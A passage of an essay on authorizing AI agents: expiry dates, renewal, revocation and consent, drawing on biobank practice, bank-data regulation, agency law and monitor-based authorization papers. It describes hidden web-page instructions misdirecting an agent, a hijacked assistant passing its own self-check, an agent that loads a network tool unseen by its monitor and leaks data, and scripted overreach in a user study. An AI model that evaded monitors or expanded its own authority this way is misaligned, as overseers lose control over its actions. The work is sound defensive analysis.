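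Biobanks have had to define withdrawal more precisely than most agent menus do. *The evolution of withdrawal* reports that LifeGene offers participants three levels of withdrawal, "no further contact", "no further access" and "no further use", and asks them to confirm their choice in writing. LifeGene keeps a minimal record afterwards, partly to avoid contacting the person again. For a travel assistant, the equivalents might be "stop messaging me", "stop reading my inbox" and "stop using what you already have". Developers who offer a single off switch should make clear which of these it does.

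LifeGene also keeps using the samples and data of people who lose touch without withdrawing. Under standing permission for an agent, silence likewise counts as consent. A regular list of bookings would at least remind a forgetful principal that the assistant exists.

### What revocation cannot undo

Revocation applies to future actions. Under the Swedish bill, a database may not release a person's data to research projects after that person withdraws. If the person asks, the university must also notify the projects that already have the data, but the provision doesn't itself require them to return or delete it. A laboratory also can't return a sample it has used up.

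An agent can do damage within seconds. Jenkins and colleagues describe an agent that gives a user's address to a restaurant while trying to book a table. The booking fails and the agent tries somewhere else, but the first restaurant still has the address. Once someone has read an acceptance email, the principal can only send a correction. A principal who cancels a flight might get a full refund, pay a fee or lose the whole amount, depending on the fare.

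The right to withdraw is therefore more useful for some permissions than for others. If the assistant can only read the calendar, it keeps some knowledge of past and planned meetings after its access is revoked. If it can hold hotel rooms, the principal can usually release them. But if it has standing permission to buy non-refundable flights, revocation can't recover the money for the first bad purchase. To prevent that purchase, the principal has to rely on the limits of the grant and whatever checks them.

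## The case for an expiry date

An expiry date protects people who forget to revoke a permission. Suppose someone authorizes an assistant to book travel until 30 June, then changes jobs in May and forgets about the assistant. The permission still ends on 30 June, whereas one with no expiry date would last until someone revoked it.

Expiry also limits the damage when a revocation arrives late or never reaches some of the agents and services involved. The issuer can include an expiry date in the credential from the start, so a hotel's server can check the date against its own clock and refuse a booking after expiry without contacting anyone. This is most useful when the principal has no working way to stop the agent.

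An expiry date also makes the first decision less important. A principal who isn't sure about an assistant can authorize it for a month, and the authorization will end unless they renew it.

Permissions that expire unless renewed can also end while people still want them. If the principal misses a reminder to renew in June, the assistant won't rebook a connection that the airline cancels on 1 July. For most purchases, stopping too early is a safer mistake than continuing too long, since the principal can still book the trip themselves. For an agent that pays the rent or reorders medicine, stopping without notice may be worse.

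### Dates, counts, finished tasks and disuse

*Overlaying Governance* treats a time limit as a condition attached to a delegation. In its example, a user named Bob lets an agent act for him for one hour. During that time, the agent can open a design folder that Bob has permission to view. When the agent requests the folder, the system looks for a chain of valid delegations leading back to a person with access. After an hour, Bob's delegation is no longer valid, so the agent loses access to the folder. A second agent that got its authority only through the first should lose access at the same time, because its chain includes the same delegation. The condition can also set a start time, so Bob could approve a delegation in March that takes effect in May.

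A calendar date is easy to understand, but it doesn't limit how much the agent does before then. A count of uses sets that limit. An authorization for "my next five trips" ends after the fifth trip, whether that takes a month or three years. But if the principal takes three trips and then stops traveling, the other two bookings remain available indefinitely. "Five trips or 30 June, whichever comes first" limits both the number of bookings and how long they remain available.

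Ending an authorization when the task is complete comes closest to what the principal wanted, because permission to book the Vienna trip has no purpose once the assistant has booked it. But somebody has to decide when the task is finished, and if the agent decides, it also controls how long it keeps its authority. It is safer to rely on an outside event, such as the hotel's confirmation or the departure of the return flight. Surapani and colleagues list task completion among the events that should trigger revocation, but they note that ordinary OAuth scopes can't express it. In practice, the authorization often has to expire on a set date instead.

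Expiry through disuse is meant to remove abandoned permissions. A rule might end the assistant's access after 60 days without activity, which works for an assistant that acts only on request. But an assistant that checks fares every Monday would never reach 60 days without activity, even if the principal hasn't opened a report since January. The 60 days should therefore run from the principal's last involvement, such as reading a report or giving an instruction. Disuse is also a poor test for permissions that people rarely need, because someone who goes to one conference a year would find the permission expired every time.

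An assistant's setup can outlast its authorization. Surapani and colleagues propose four states for an agent's identity (registered, active, suspended and retired), partly so that its records survive when its authority ends. When a grant expires, the assistant could be suspended with its settings intact, and the principal could then approve a new grant without starting over.

### A long-lived grant that issues short-lived keys

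The design by Kaul and colleagues for agents that work on a schedule, which they call AgentBound, combines a long-lived grant with a new short-lived key for each run. They call the grant a "standing delegation", although its hard expiry date makes it a time-limited authorization in ordinary terms, and they call the key a "task delegation". For a fare check every Monday until the end of June, the process would go like this:

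1. On 1 March the owner signs a delegation that lets the agent search for flights and hold fares on Mondays until 30 June. The agent can't use this document to do anything at the airline.
2. Each Monday the system checks that the delegation is still valid. It also fetches the latest version of the owner's rules of conduct for the agent, which Kaul and colleagues call a constitution.
3. The system creates a credential for that Monday's run. The credential has its own task number, a scope within the delegation's limits, a short lifetime and a reference to the exact version of the rules.
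4. Before each action, AgentBound compares the proposal with the delegation, the owner's rules and a description of what the action would change on the airline's site. The strictest of the three judgments wins.
5. The credential expires soon after the run. After 30 June the system can't create another.

If each key lasts an hour, the agent holds a working key for 17 or 18 hours over the four months, instead of about 2,900. The owner can also adjust the agent between runs. For example, a rule against overnight connections added on Sunday applies on Monday without a new authorization. Neither such a rule nor a later approval can widen the delegation. If an action is waiting for review on 30 June and the owner approves it the next day, the expired delegation should still block it.

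Short-lived keys don't stop a web page with hidden instructions from misdirecting the agent during the hour when its key works, and Kaul and colleagues leave this kind of attack outside the framework. Short-lived keys also don't end a grant that the owner no longer wants. If the owner forgets about the grant, the expiry date that matters is the one on the standing delegation, which AgentBound leaves the owner to choose.

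### The numbers regulators chose for bank data

Regulators have had to choose an expiry date for apps that read people's bank accounts, such as budgeting tools that collect transactions from several banks. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1033.421 Third party obligations* lets a company collect a customer's data for at most one year after the customer's latest authorization. To continue, the company must get a new authorization by the anniversary. The rule also requires the first disclosure the customer sees to mention this limit.

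If a customer stays silent, this rule requires the company to stop collecting data. The company must also stop using and keeping the data it already has, unless it still reasonably needs that data to provide the service the customer requested. If the customer explicitly revokes authorization, the company has the same duties and must also notify the bank, any intermediary that handles the data and any other company it has shared the data with.

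The one-year limit is still law, but the CFPB can't enforce it. Orrick InfoBytes' *District court halts CFPB from enforcing Section 1033 rule* (2025) reports that on 29 October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky delayed the rule's compliance dates until the CFPB finishes reconsidering the rule. The appeal is on hold. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) adds that the injunction binds only the CFPB, so state officials might argue that they can enforce the rule. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026), the CFPB had sent a replacement to the White House for review by August 2026 but had not made its contents public. The CFPB had earlier asked for comments on who may act as a consumer's representative, and the answer could affect AI agents as much as any change to the one-year limit.

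In the UK, customers originally had to log in to their bank again every 90 days to keep an app connected. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) dropped that requirement in November 2021. OBIE's *FCA publishes changes to 90-day reauthentication rules* (2021) explains that customers now reconfirm their consent with the app instead. Phillips-Jones notes that this depends on the bank adopting an exemption from the login rule. The EU kept the bank login but lengthened the interval from 90 to 180 days.

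The UK's 90-day reconfirmation still appears to be in force. *UK data consent changes*, documentation from Yapily, a company that connects apps to banks, describes it as a current duty. But the government published its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* in July 2026, and Linklaters' *UK to future-proof payment services* describes a plan to move the authentication rules from legislation into the FCA's own rulebook, which would make it easier for the FCA to change the interval.

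The old UK rule also offers some evidence of what happens when a permission expires. RegTech Africa reports that the FCA cited a trade association's figure that 20–40% of customers were lost at the 90-day mark. Credit Connect's *FCA to scrap 90-day open banking rule* (2021) puts the loss above 50% but gives no source. Duncan (2021) quotes the FCA's reference to "high customer drop-out rates", which gives no number.

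These figures are weak evidence about renewal in general. The first comes from a trade association whose members presumably wanted the rule gone, and all the figures concern logging in with the bank, which takes more effort than confirming consent inside the app. A customer with accounts at three banks had to log in to each one every 90 days. The figures also combine customers who still wanted the app but gave up on the login, which is a drawback of expiry, with customers who had stopped caring about the app, for whom the rule worked as it should. Without knowing the size of each group, nobody can tell whether a 30% loss is mostly a failure or mostly a success.

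### What the best interval depends on

A simple model helps show why one regulator might reasonably choose 90 days and another a year. Its values are invented for illustration, and no study appears to have measured them for AI agents.

Suppose a permission expires every T days, and the principal then reviews it and renews it if they still want it. Each review imposes a burden c in time and annoyance. A permission that still fits the principal's wishes goes stale at a rate of λ (lambda) per day, and a stale permission does harm h per day through unwanted bookings or needless access to private email.

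Reviews every T days cost c/T a day. A grant that goes stale at a random moment between two reviews stays stale for T/2 days on average, so stale grants add about hλT/2 a day:

daily cost = c/T + hλT/2

Longer intervals make the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at

T* = √(2c/(hλ))

Say a review costs $1, a grant goes stale at a rate of 0.01 a day (so it lasts 100 days on average), and a stale grant costs $2 a day. The best interval between reviews is then √(2/0.02), or 10 days, at a total cost of 20 cents a day. If a stale grant costs $200 a day, a hundred times as much, the best interval shrinks only tenfold, to one day, because of the square root.

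The square root also limits the cost of bad guesses, which is some help when nobody knows the true values. With $2 of daily harm, an interval of 5 or 20 days costs 25 cents a day, only 5 cents more than the best choice.

For long intervals, the formula overstates the cost because a grant that is already stale can't go stale again. The exact share of time a grant spends stale is 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT). The table uses this exact share, with c = $1 and λ = 0.01, and includes the three intervals from the bank-data rules.

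| Days between reviews | Daily cost if a stale grant costs $2 a day | Daily cost if it costs $200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.01 | $2.00 |
| 10 | $0.20 | $9.77 |
| 90 | $0.69 | $68.14 |
| 180 | $1.08 | $107.26 |
| 365 | $1.47 | $146.63 |

The regulators' intervals look far too long for this imaginary assistant, but a budgeting app that only reads transactions may do much less harm. If the app's permission goes stale on average once every 1,000 days and then costs 25 cents a day, the best interval is about 89 days. An assistant that can spend money could need a much shorter interval than the app, even when the same person uses both.

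The cost of a review should also include the cost of permissions that lapse by mistake. Suppose 30% of principals who still want the assistant miss the renewal, and each lapse costs $10 in lost bookings and time. The average cost of a review then rises from $1 to $4, and the best interval for the $2 case doubles to 20 days. The 30% is the middle of the trade association's range, although that range probably includes people who were glad to leave.

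### When the principal doesn't really look

So far the principal has noticed every stale grant at the next review. A tired principal may approve one without thinking. If each review catches a stale grant with probability q, the first review still comes after T/2 days on average, but the principal then needs 1/q − 1 further reviews on average, each T days apart. The mean stale period becomes

T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2)

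If the principal misses half of the stale grants at each review (q = 0.5), a grant stays stale for an average of 1.5 review intervals instead of 0.5. The best interval in the $2 case then falls from 10 days to about 5.8. If people miss stale grants at a fixed rate, they should review more often.

But attention may itself depend on how often the requests come, since people can get used to them and stop reading. One way to represent this is

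q = T²/(T² + τ²)

where τ (tau) is the interval at which the principal catches half of the stale grants. With τ = 5 days, someone who gets a request every 10 days catches 80% of them, and someone who gets one every day catches about 4%. The daily cost is now

c/T + hλ(T/2 + τ²/T)

and the best interval is

T* = √(2c/(hλ) + 2τ²)

In the $2 case this is √150, or about 12.2 days. When inattention was constant, the principal had to review more often to make up for it, but when frequent requests cause the inattention, the principal does better with fewer requests.

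The change is more striking for a dangerous permission. With $200 of daily harm, an attentive principal should review every day. If frequent requests make the principal less attentive, the best interval is about 7.1 days, and daily reviews would cost more than three times as much as weekly ones. More harm barely shortens this interval, because the term 2τ² stays the same as h grows.

That floor exists because attention here falls faster than the interval shrinks, and it would disappear if attention fell only in proportion to the interval. Still, a riskier permission does not always need more frequent expiry. If people stop reading requests when they come too often, the principal needs some other protection.

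### Work that doesn't fit the clock

Surapani and colleagues point out that a token can remain valid after its task is complete or expire in the middle of the work. In the first case, the agent keeps authority it no longer needs, as with the airline token that stayed valid for 87 days after the conference was cancelled. In the second, the task can be left half done. Suppose the assistant has a two-hour permission to book the Vienna trip. It buys a non-refundable flight after an hour and fifty minutes, but the permission expires before it can book a hotel.

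A longer limit makes the second problem rarer but the first one worse. The agent could instead check the remaining time before it starts anything irreversible, and ask for an extension while the principal can still change the plan. The authorization might also let the agent clean up after expiry, for instance by releasing a hotel room on hold, but not buy anything new.

An assistant that asks for more time needs to explain the situation. Surapani and colleagues warn that an authorization that expires partway through a task may have to be replaced without anyone reconstructing what it was for. "Renew access to the hotel site?" gives the principal very little information. "Your flight is booked and can't be refunded. May I spend up to $310 on the hotel?" is easier to decide. It also shows that refusing would now be expensive, and the assistant should have told the principal that before buying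 the flight.

Surapani and colleagues recommend that a system track several things besides the token's lifetime, including the task's lifetime, the time of the last policy check and the number of actions so far. A call that is fine as the first step of a task may be wrong as the fiftieth. They also warn that if systems ask for fresh authorization too often, people will choose broad "remember my approval" grants to avoid the requests. A very short expiry could lead the principal to grant the same standing permission it was supposed to replace.

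### Limits on money and actions

An agent can also do great harm well before a short permission ends. If a grant allows hotel bookings of up to $900 each for one hour, a faulty agent that makes one booking a minute can commit the principal to $54,000. A year-long grant with a total budget of $2,000 would risk much less. Similarly, Bob's agent has access to the design folder for only an hour, but it could copy the folder in a few seconds.

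The cost model leaves out immediate losses, because it assumes that harm builds up steadily for as long as a grant is stale. Suppose each stale grant also causes an average loss of $50 before anyone could review it. If grants go stale at a rate of 0.01 a day, that adds about 48 cents to the daily cost with a review every ten days, more than twice the 20 cents that the $2 example cost in total at its best interval. Daily reviews wouldn't lower the added cost. Yearly reviews would bring it down to about 13 cents, but only because the grant would already be stale for most of the year. A spending limit that cut the average immediate loss to $5 would save about 43 cents a day with a review every ten days, and no change of expiry date could save as much.

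To hold total spending to $900, the system also has to attach the allowance to the long-lived grant and subtract every purchase from it. In a two-level design like AgentBound, each new run's key could otherwise come with its own $900 allowance, which would permit $16,200 of spending over eighteen Mondays.

Budgets work less well for reading, because a private email has no natural price. A principal can limit the assistant to certain folders or a number of messages, but Surapani and colleagues warn that an agent can combine calendar, location and email records to infer things that no single record discloses. They list limiting this kind of accumulation among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. An expiry date at least stops the assistant from reading email that arrives later. It doesn't remove what the assistant has already read, so the grant also needs a rule like the CFPB's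 for the data the assistant still holds when permission ends.

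## The case for permission that must be renewed

An expiry date ends a permission whether the principal still wants it or has forgotten it. Renewal is meant to distinguish these cases by asking the principal whether to keep the permission, which ends if they don't answer.

Permission can also come up for renewal when an agent's abilities change, not only on a set date. Someone who authorized an assistant to draft emails has a good reason to reconsider that permission when the assistant becomes able to spend money, no matter how long ago they gave it.

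### Three meanings of continuous authorization

"Continuous authorization" can refer to any of these arrangements:

- Scheduled renewal: the principal confirms the permission at intervals, such as every three months.
- Renewal on change: the principal confirms it when something relevant changes, such as the assistant's tools.
- Automatic rechecking: software tests whether certain conditions still hold, without asking anyone.

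Scheduled renewal, renewal on change, and automatic rechecking differ most clearly in how they treat a grant that the principal has forgotten. Scheduled renewal ends the grant at the next renewal date. Renewal on change ends it at the next relevant change, which may be years away. Automatic rechecking may never end it, because an assistant that makes bookings can pass every check even when nobody wants the bookings.

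Automatic rechecking carries out the principal's decision. If they set a limit of $900 and the software refuses a $950 hotel, it is following their instruction. But a passed check adds no new consent. However many checks the price passes, the principal may no longer want to travel. A grant that only software rechecks is a standing or time-limited authorization with better enforcement. It becomes a renewed authorization only if some failed checks lead to a question for the principal.

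### Dynamic consent and its variants

Biobank researchers have designed several ways to go back to people after they first consent. In *Dynamic consent: a patient interface for twenty-first century research networks* (2014), Kaye, Whitley and colleagues object that a paper form fixes people's decisions when they join, although the research may continue for decades. They propose an online account where participants could combine broad and study-specific consent and revise their choices. Participants could also choose how often to hear from the biobank, pause contact during an illness, or leave one study without leaving the biobank.

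Software then attaches the participant's choices to the data as machine-readable rules, known as "sticky policies", so a laboratory that receives the data later can see what the participant allowed. An assistant could pass on a rule such as "no non-refundable fares" in a similar way when it hands a flight search to another agent, though the rule would work only if the other agent's software obeyed it.

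Critics worry that dynamic consent would make participants consent over and over. Kaye and colleagues reply that a participant can still give broad consent and receive no updates, because dynamic consent is a tool for obtaining and managing consent rather than an alternative to broad consent. This answers the worry, but it also means that such a participant never has to confirm anything again, so they have given a standing authorization with a better interface for managing it. Bruns and Winkler similarly separate the technology from the consent model, and argue that dynamic consent is a distinct model only if researchers ask participants about every study.

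Dynamic consent remains largely at pilot scale in biobanks, and broad consent is still the international default, according to *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis* (2026), a review of biobank guidelines.

Meta-consent lets people decide in advance how researchers should ask for their consent. *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data* (Ploug and Holm, 2017) offers four settings for each type of data or research: a request for every project, consent to broad categories, consent to everything, or refusal of everything. People should also get regular reminders to review their settings.

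Ploug and Holm invited 1,000 Danish adults to choose, in a phone app, when researchers must ask to use their data, and 221 did. For private commercial research, 62% wanted a request for every project and 15% consented to everything. For public research, the figures were 30% and 45%. The median user spent less than four and a half minutes in the app. Because the study was anonymous, the choices had no effect on anyone's data. The study therefore didn't test how people would feel about receiving the requests they chose.

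The app also estimated how many future requests each person's choices would lead to, and agent developers could do the same. A principal who wants the travel assistant to ask before every email might change their mind after reading "These settings would have produced 140 questions last month."

Another variant is notice with a right to object, which Bruns and Winkler call "dynamically informed, broad consent". *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* (van Gils-Schmidt, Hinrichsen and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 members and representatives of German patient organizations, who generally supported sharing data but criticized broad consent for telling them too little and lasting too long. Notice helps with the first complaint, but it doesn't shorten the consent, which continues unless the person objects.

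Many people don't accept notice as a substitute for a request. *Respecting Autonomy Over Time* (Wallace, Gourna and colleagues, 2015) reports the views of participants in an American cohort study whose researchers wanted to deposit data in a federal genetics database. Ninety percent thought it important that the researchers ask them, 40% found an opt-out unacceptable, and 67% found notice alone unacceptable. In *Public Views on Models for Accessing Genomic and Health Data for Research*, people's willingness to have their genetic data reused did not differ significantly between notice and no consent at all.

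The parents surveyed in *Sharing longitudinal, non-biological birth cohort data* were more relaxed. Among those who wanted researchers to obtain consent before sharing de-identified data, 47% preferred an opt-out and only about 10% wanted a request every two years. The survey was about non-biological data, which may explain part of the difference.

With scheduled renewal, permission ends by default, and this loses people who would have been happy to stay. Wallace and colleagues note that MONICA, an international heart disease study, lost 13% of its members when it asked for new consent, mostly because they refused or did not respond.

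Notice from an AI agent gives the principal control only if it arrives early enough to act on. The message "I'll buy this ticket at 6 p.m. unless you object" lets the principal stop the purchase, but "I bought this ticket" comes too late. Even the first message doesn't help a principal who is on a plane at 6 p.m.

### Which changes call for a new question

Researchers call it re-consent when they ask participants again after a change. Wallace and colleagues found too few comparable studies to say exactly when it is necessary, but the changes that commentators think may require it include:

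- a major change to the study's methods
- research on a new, unrelated condition
- adding genetics to a study that had none, or moving to sequencing whole genomes
- research on a controversial topic, such as violent behavior

Commentators generally think researchers can skip re-consent for minor changes that add no risk, or when the cost would be out of proportion to the risk. In its guidance, the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences tells investigators to ask for consent again when conditions or procedures materially change, and also periodically in long studies.

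Terms such as "major" and "controversial" are open to interpretation. Some people consider commercial research controversial, but when a British study of ageing let participants or their families opt out of commercial use, very few did. Wallace and colleagues found that professionals are generally more cautious than participants, most of whom agree when researchers ask. It isn't clear whether those participants had no objection to the new research or appreciated being asked.

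Dixon-Woods, Kocman and colleagues (2017), in *A qualitative study of participants' views on re-consent in a longitudinal biobank*, interviewed 24 volunteers from Generation Scotland, a large biobank, about eight possible changes to an imaginary biobank for heart research. The volunteers asked whether the new research stayed within their original bargain, which the researchers call a logic of boundaries. They also asked whether it could harm them or damage trust in the project, a logic of risk.

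Checking the heart data against police records made 17 of the 24 volunteers think about risk, while a study of diet and educational achievement did so for only four. The volunteers disagreed about every change. Some thought cancer or brain research served the same purpose as heart research, and others thought it changed the nature of the biobank. Volunteers who wanted to be asked didn't necessarily want to refuse. One thought a commercial company might produce a breakthrough, but wanted the biobank to get separate permission because the original agreement had excluded companies.

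Dixon-Woods and colleagues conclude that no simple rule about scope can predict which changes people want to be asked about. The sample was small and the biobank was imaginary, but neither easily explains such wide disagreement. Most of the volunteers wanted a menu of choices at the start. They also wanted an oversight body, including participants, to decide when the biobank must ask again, though that body could not always agree on their behalf. The makers of AI assistants could similarly have a panel of users decide which updates require asking for permission again.

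In *Expanding the boundaries of previously obtained informed consent in research*, Lutomski, Rainey and colleagues (2023) held focus groups with 36 Dutch women from a breast cancer study. The women wanted to update their consent after an agreed period, such as ten years, and also when researchers added new data or changed the conditions or the outside parties involved.

### A ceiling and a list of permitted changes

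Zhaoxi Zhang and Xiaomei Zhang give renewal on change an exact form in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* Under their model, the principal's grant fixes three things:

- B, the effect ceiling: everything the agent may ever do under this grant.
- P₀, the initial authority: what it may do at the start, which must lie within the ceiling (P₀ ⊆ B).
- The transition envelope: a list of the kinds of change after which the grant stays valid.

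A monitor, which is software that the agent can't alter, stores the grant and checks each action with a protected effect, such as sending a message or charging a card. As the work proceeds, the system can propose a different set of powers, P_prop. It can always propose fewer. To add a power, or to swap one for another, it must meet a condition written into the grant, such as a record of good performance. The monitor then removes anything above the ceiling:

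P_t = P_prop ∩ B

Here P_t is the agent's authority at time t, and ∩ keeps only what appears in both sets. Only a new grant from the principal can replace B.

The list works separately from the ceiling. If a change falls outside the list, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is well below the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a switch to another model provider. The new model may have the same powers as the old one, but it isn't the agent the user approved.

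### The assistant learns to pay, then starts to send

Suppose the principal lets the travel assistant read the calendar, hold hotel rooms, draft emails, and send emails to the conference organizers. These four powers make up B. Sending is switched off at first, so P₀ contains only the other three.

The assistant's maker then adds a payment tool. Later, the assistant finishes drafting an acceptance and is ready to send it. The list and the ceiling together determine what happens in each case.

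| Change | On the list? | Under the ceiling? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New payment tool | No | No | The monitor suspends the whole grant |
| New payment tool | Yes | No | The grant continues, without payments |
| Drafting to sending | No | Yes | The monitor suspends the whole grant |
| Drafting to sending | Yes | Yes | The grant continues, and sending starts once the condition is met |

In the first row, the assistant can't hold a room until the principal responds. It might ask, "I can now pay by card. Should I carry on without payments, or may I spend up to $310 on the Vienna hotel?" Either answer leads to a new grant, but only the second raises the ceiling.

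The move from drafting emails to sending them is easier to miss, because the model, the instructions and the email tool all stay the same. Only the consequences change, since the principal can delete a draft but can't recall a sent email. A system that checked only for new tools would not detect the change.

The condition for switching on sending also matters. The assistant can't meet it alone if the principal must first approve five drafts, but a hijacked assistant can if it only has to pass its own quality check. Zhang and Zhang accept this kind of self-check as a way to reduce ordinary mistakes, but not as protection against an attacker. When sending depends on a self-check, the only guarantee is the ceiling B, and the principal should treat everything under it as something the assistant may one day do.

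An agent's authority also tends to rise to the maximum and stay there, because old evidence of good performance doesn't expire. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing powers that the agent hasn't used for a while. This reduces everyday exposure, although the agent can earn those powers back the same way as before.

### Why a change in the agent can't raise the ceiling

Zhang and Zhang prove what they call a non-amplification theorem. However the agent changes, each of its protected effects stays within at least one ceiling that the user issued, provided that four assumptions hold:

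- Complete mediation: every protected effect has to go through the monitor.
- Sound requests: an action never does more than the monitor has verified that it requests.
- Containment: all authority in use, including authority passed to other agents, lies within a ceiling issued by the user.
- Monitor integrity: the agent has no control over the monitor.

Write Req(a) for the effects that the monitor has verified action a to request, and Eff(S, a) for the effects it actually has when the agent is in state S. For any action the monitor lets through at time t,

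Eff(S_t, a_t) ⊆ Req(a_t) ⊆ P_t ⊆ B

The first step holds because requests are sound. The second holds because the monitor allows only requests within the agent's current authority, and the third because the monitor has already removed everything above the ceiling. Every protected effect goes through the monitor, so the three steps apply to all of them.

The proof is short because it assumes so much. The assumption that requests are sound may be the hardest to guarantee. If a hotel turns an unpaid hold into a paid booking after 24 hours, a request to "hold a room" does more than the monitor approved, and the first step of the proof fails.

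In a longer version, Zhang and Zhang derive containment from rules about delegation instead of assuming it. An agent can never pass on more authority than it has. Each action must also rely on a single grant, so an agent can't combine two narrow permissions to justify something neither allows.

The theorem doesn't cover bad choices or leaks that stay within the permitted effects. For example, the assistant could hold a room for the wrong week. It could also see a job interview in the calendar and mention it to the conference organizers, since the grant allows both reading the calendar and writing to the organizers.

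### Six kinds of change

Someone has to know what can change before deciding what belongs on the list. Zhang and Zhang describe six classes of change, shown here with examples for the travel assistant.

| Class | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | The maker switches models, or the assistant saves a new rule | Reassess the agent, and continue only if the list allows the change |
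| Capability | The assistant gets a payment tool | Recalculate its authority, then reduce it or ask for a new grant |
| Delegation | A second agent takes over the hotel search | Give that agent less authority, for that search only |
| Task or phase | The assistant moves from drafting to sending | Tie its authority to the phase, and check at the move |
| Trust context | Text from a hotel's website becomes a saved instruction | Track the source, and review before high-impact actions |
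| Enforcement | The maker weakens the approval prompts | Block actions until someone outside the agent approves the change |

The classes overlap. A saved instruction from a hotel's website, for example, changes both the control state and the trust context. A change's class also doesn't determine whether the change is acceptable. The same model update might be acceptable for an assistant that reads a calendar but not for one that makes payments.

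Zhang and Zhang compare their approach with two simpler rules. One ends the grant whenever the agent's stored state changes, which would suspend the assistant even for recording that the principal likes aisle seats. The other ends it only when the list of tools changes, so the grant would stay in force despite a new model, a new phase or a weaker approval system.

### Old evidence about a new agent

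Suppose the maker tested the assistant on 500 bookings in May and found few errors, then replaced the model in September. The test report is still genuine and accurate, but it describes the old model's performance, not that of the model now handling the bookings.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, makes this distinction part of an authorization system. A piece of evidence e can support an agent's authority at time t only if it meets both parts of a test:

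Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, X_t)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and X_t is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. The May report passes the first part and may fail the second.

The evidence that supports an agent's authority can stop applying even when the agent stays the same. In Shajari's example, a trading agent is authorized to act alone under certain assumptions about the market, and then a severe disruption makes those assumptions false. The system might lower the agent's trading limit, require human approval or let it only make recommendations. New evidence can restore its authority later, but only up to a ceiling the principal sets.

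Each time the agent's authority changes, the system assigns that authority a new version number, called an epoch. An order might be approved under epoch 41 and then wait in a queue. If new evidence lowers the trading limit while it waits, epoch 42 begins, and a checkpoint in front of the broker rejects the old order. This prevents much the same failure as in Zhu and Wang's case, where a queued hotel hold became a paid booking, although here nobody has revoked anything.

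Shajari's scripted tests with a simulated broker are evidence that the software follows its rules in one field, but not that the rules prevent harm.

Most of this is automatic rechecking, which counts as renewed authorization only where the policy sends a decision back to a person. Still, the distinction is useful for deciding when a change to an agent should require renewal. The test is whether the principal's reasons for trusting the agent still apply. Those reasons may no longer apply if the agent gets a new model, even if its tools stay the same, but a new icon doesn't affect them.

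### When a human agent should know to stop

The law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, has a rule about changed circumstances. Section 3.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American law on the subject, lists two ways an agent's actual authority can end. The agent and the principal can agree on when it ends, or circumstances can arise from which the agent "should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent". A human travel agent who hears that the organizers have cancelled the Vienna conference should therefore stop booking, even if the client hasn't called and the airline login still works.

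Under the Restatement, authority also depends on the circumstances at the time of each action. Section 2.01 says that agents have actual authority only if they reasonably believe, based on what the principal has told or shown them, that the principal wants them to take that action. This resembles automatic rechecking, but it tests the principal's wishes instead of technical conditions. It also needs no list, so it can cover a change nobody anticipated, such as the client's divorce.

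The law relies on the agent's judgment, and a court can review it later. It is reasonable to give an AI agent the same discretion only to reduce its authority. If the travel assistant reads about the cancellation and stops to ask, the worst likely result is an unnecessary question or a missed booking. If it concludes from the inbox that the principal would now approve a larger budget, it is raising its own limit, and anyone who can email the principal can try to make that happen. Similarly, in Zhang and Zhang's model, an agent can always give up authority but needs more than its own opinion to gain any.

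Ending an agent's authority doesn't always protect the principal from claims by third parties. Under section 3.11 of the Restatement, the agent can keep "apparent authority" for as long as a third party reasonably believes that the agent still acts for the principal. A hotel that has taken an agent's bookings for months may have good reason to believe this, so the principal should also tell the hotel that the authority has ended. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, so applying these rules to software is an analogy.

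### Changes that nobody lists or notices

Under renewal on change, whoever writes the list of changes that don't require renewal decides which changes the principal is asked about. Zhang and Zhang give no general method for choosing the ceiling. They leave it to product presets, company policy or the rules for a task, and they count reliable lists among the main open problems. Most principals would probably accept the maker's preset. But each suspension interrupts the maker's product, so the maker has a reason to put many kinds of change on the list and rarely ask for renewal.

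Change alerts would also save nothing if they raised too many false alarms. In the earlier cost model, a review costs $1, a stale grant costs $2 a day, and the total is 20 cents a day when reviews are scheduled at the best interval. If change alerts immediately caught three quarters of stale grants, the total would fall to about 11 cents. But each false alarm would cost another $1 review, and one every 11 days would cancel the saving. Nobody knows how often false alarms would occur in practice. Zhang and Zhang propose counting how often harmless changes suspend a grant, but they have not yet done so.

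Changes that are harmless one at a time can be harmful together. Zhang and Zhang describe an agent that adds a permitted software component and then makes a permitted change to its settings. Together, these changes open a connection to the internet, and a list of permitted changes alone would not stop the agent from making them.

A change the monitor doesn't detect is worse. In another of their examples, an agent is allowed to edit code and run tests but has no network access. Its software then loads a network tool without notifying the monitor. The agent requests permission to run a test, the monitor approves, and the results go to an outside server. The monitor has applied its rules correctly to an outdated description of the agent, and every further test can send out more data. The travel assistant could face a similar problem if a calendar service began forwarding entries to another company,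 or if a model provider updated its model without announcing it.

The monitor also can't detect a change in what the principal wants. Someone may decide to travel less without writing it down anywhere the assistant can read. A scheduled question would reveal this if the principal reads it. It wouldn't reliably reveal the calendar service's new behavior, because the principal doesn't know about that either and would probably answer yes.

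## Whether repeated requests keep people in control

Single-use and renewed permission both rely on the principal reading each request and refusing when they should. Researchers have watched people answer such requests from AI agents, and the results are less reassuring than the argument for asking permission suggests.

### One simulated day under three permission systems

In August 2026, Ting Yan ran the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 US adults who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through the same scripted day, with email and calendar tasks in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon and travel planning in the evening.

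The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, posting publicly that the user was traveling, or reading the user's private messages. Yan compared three ways of handling them:

- Approving every action: 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions themselves.
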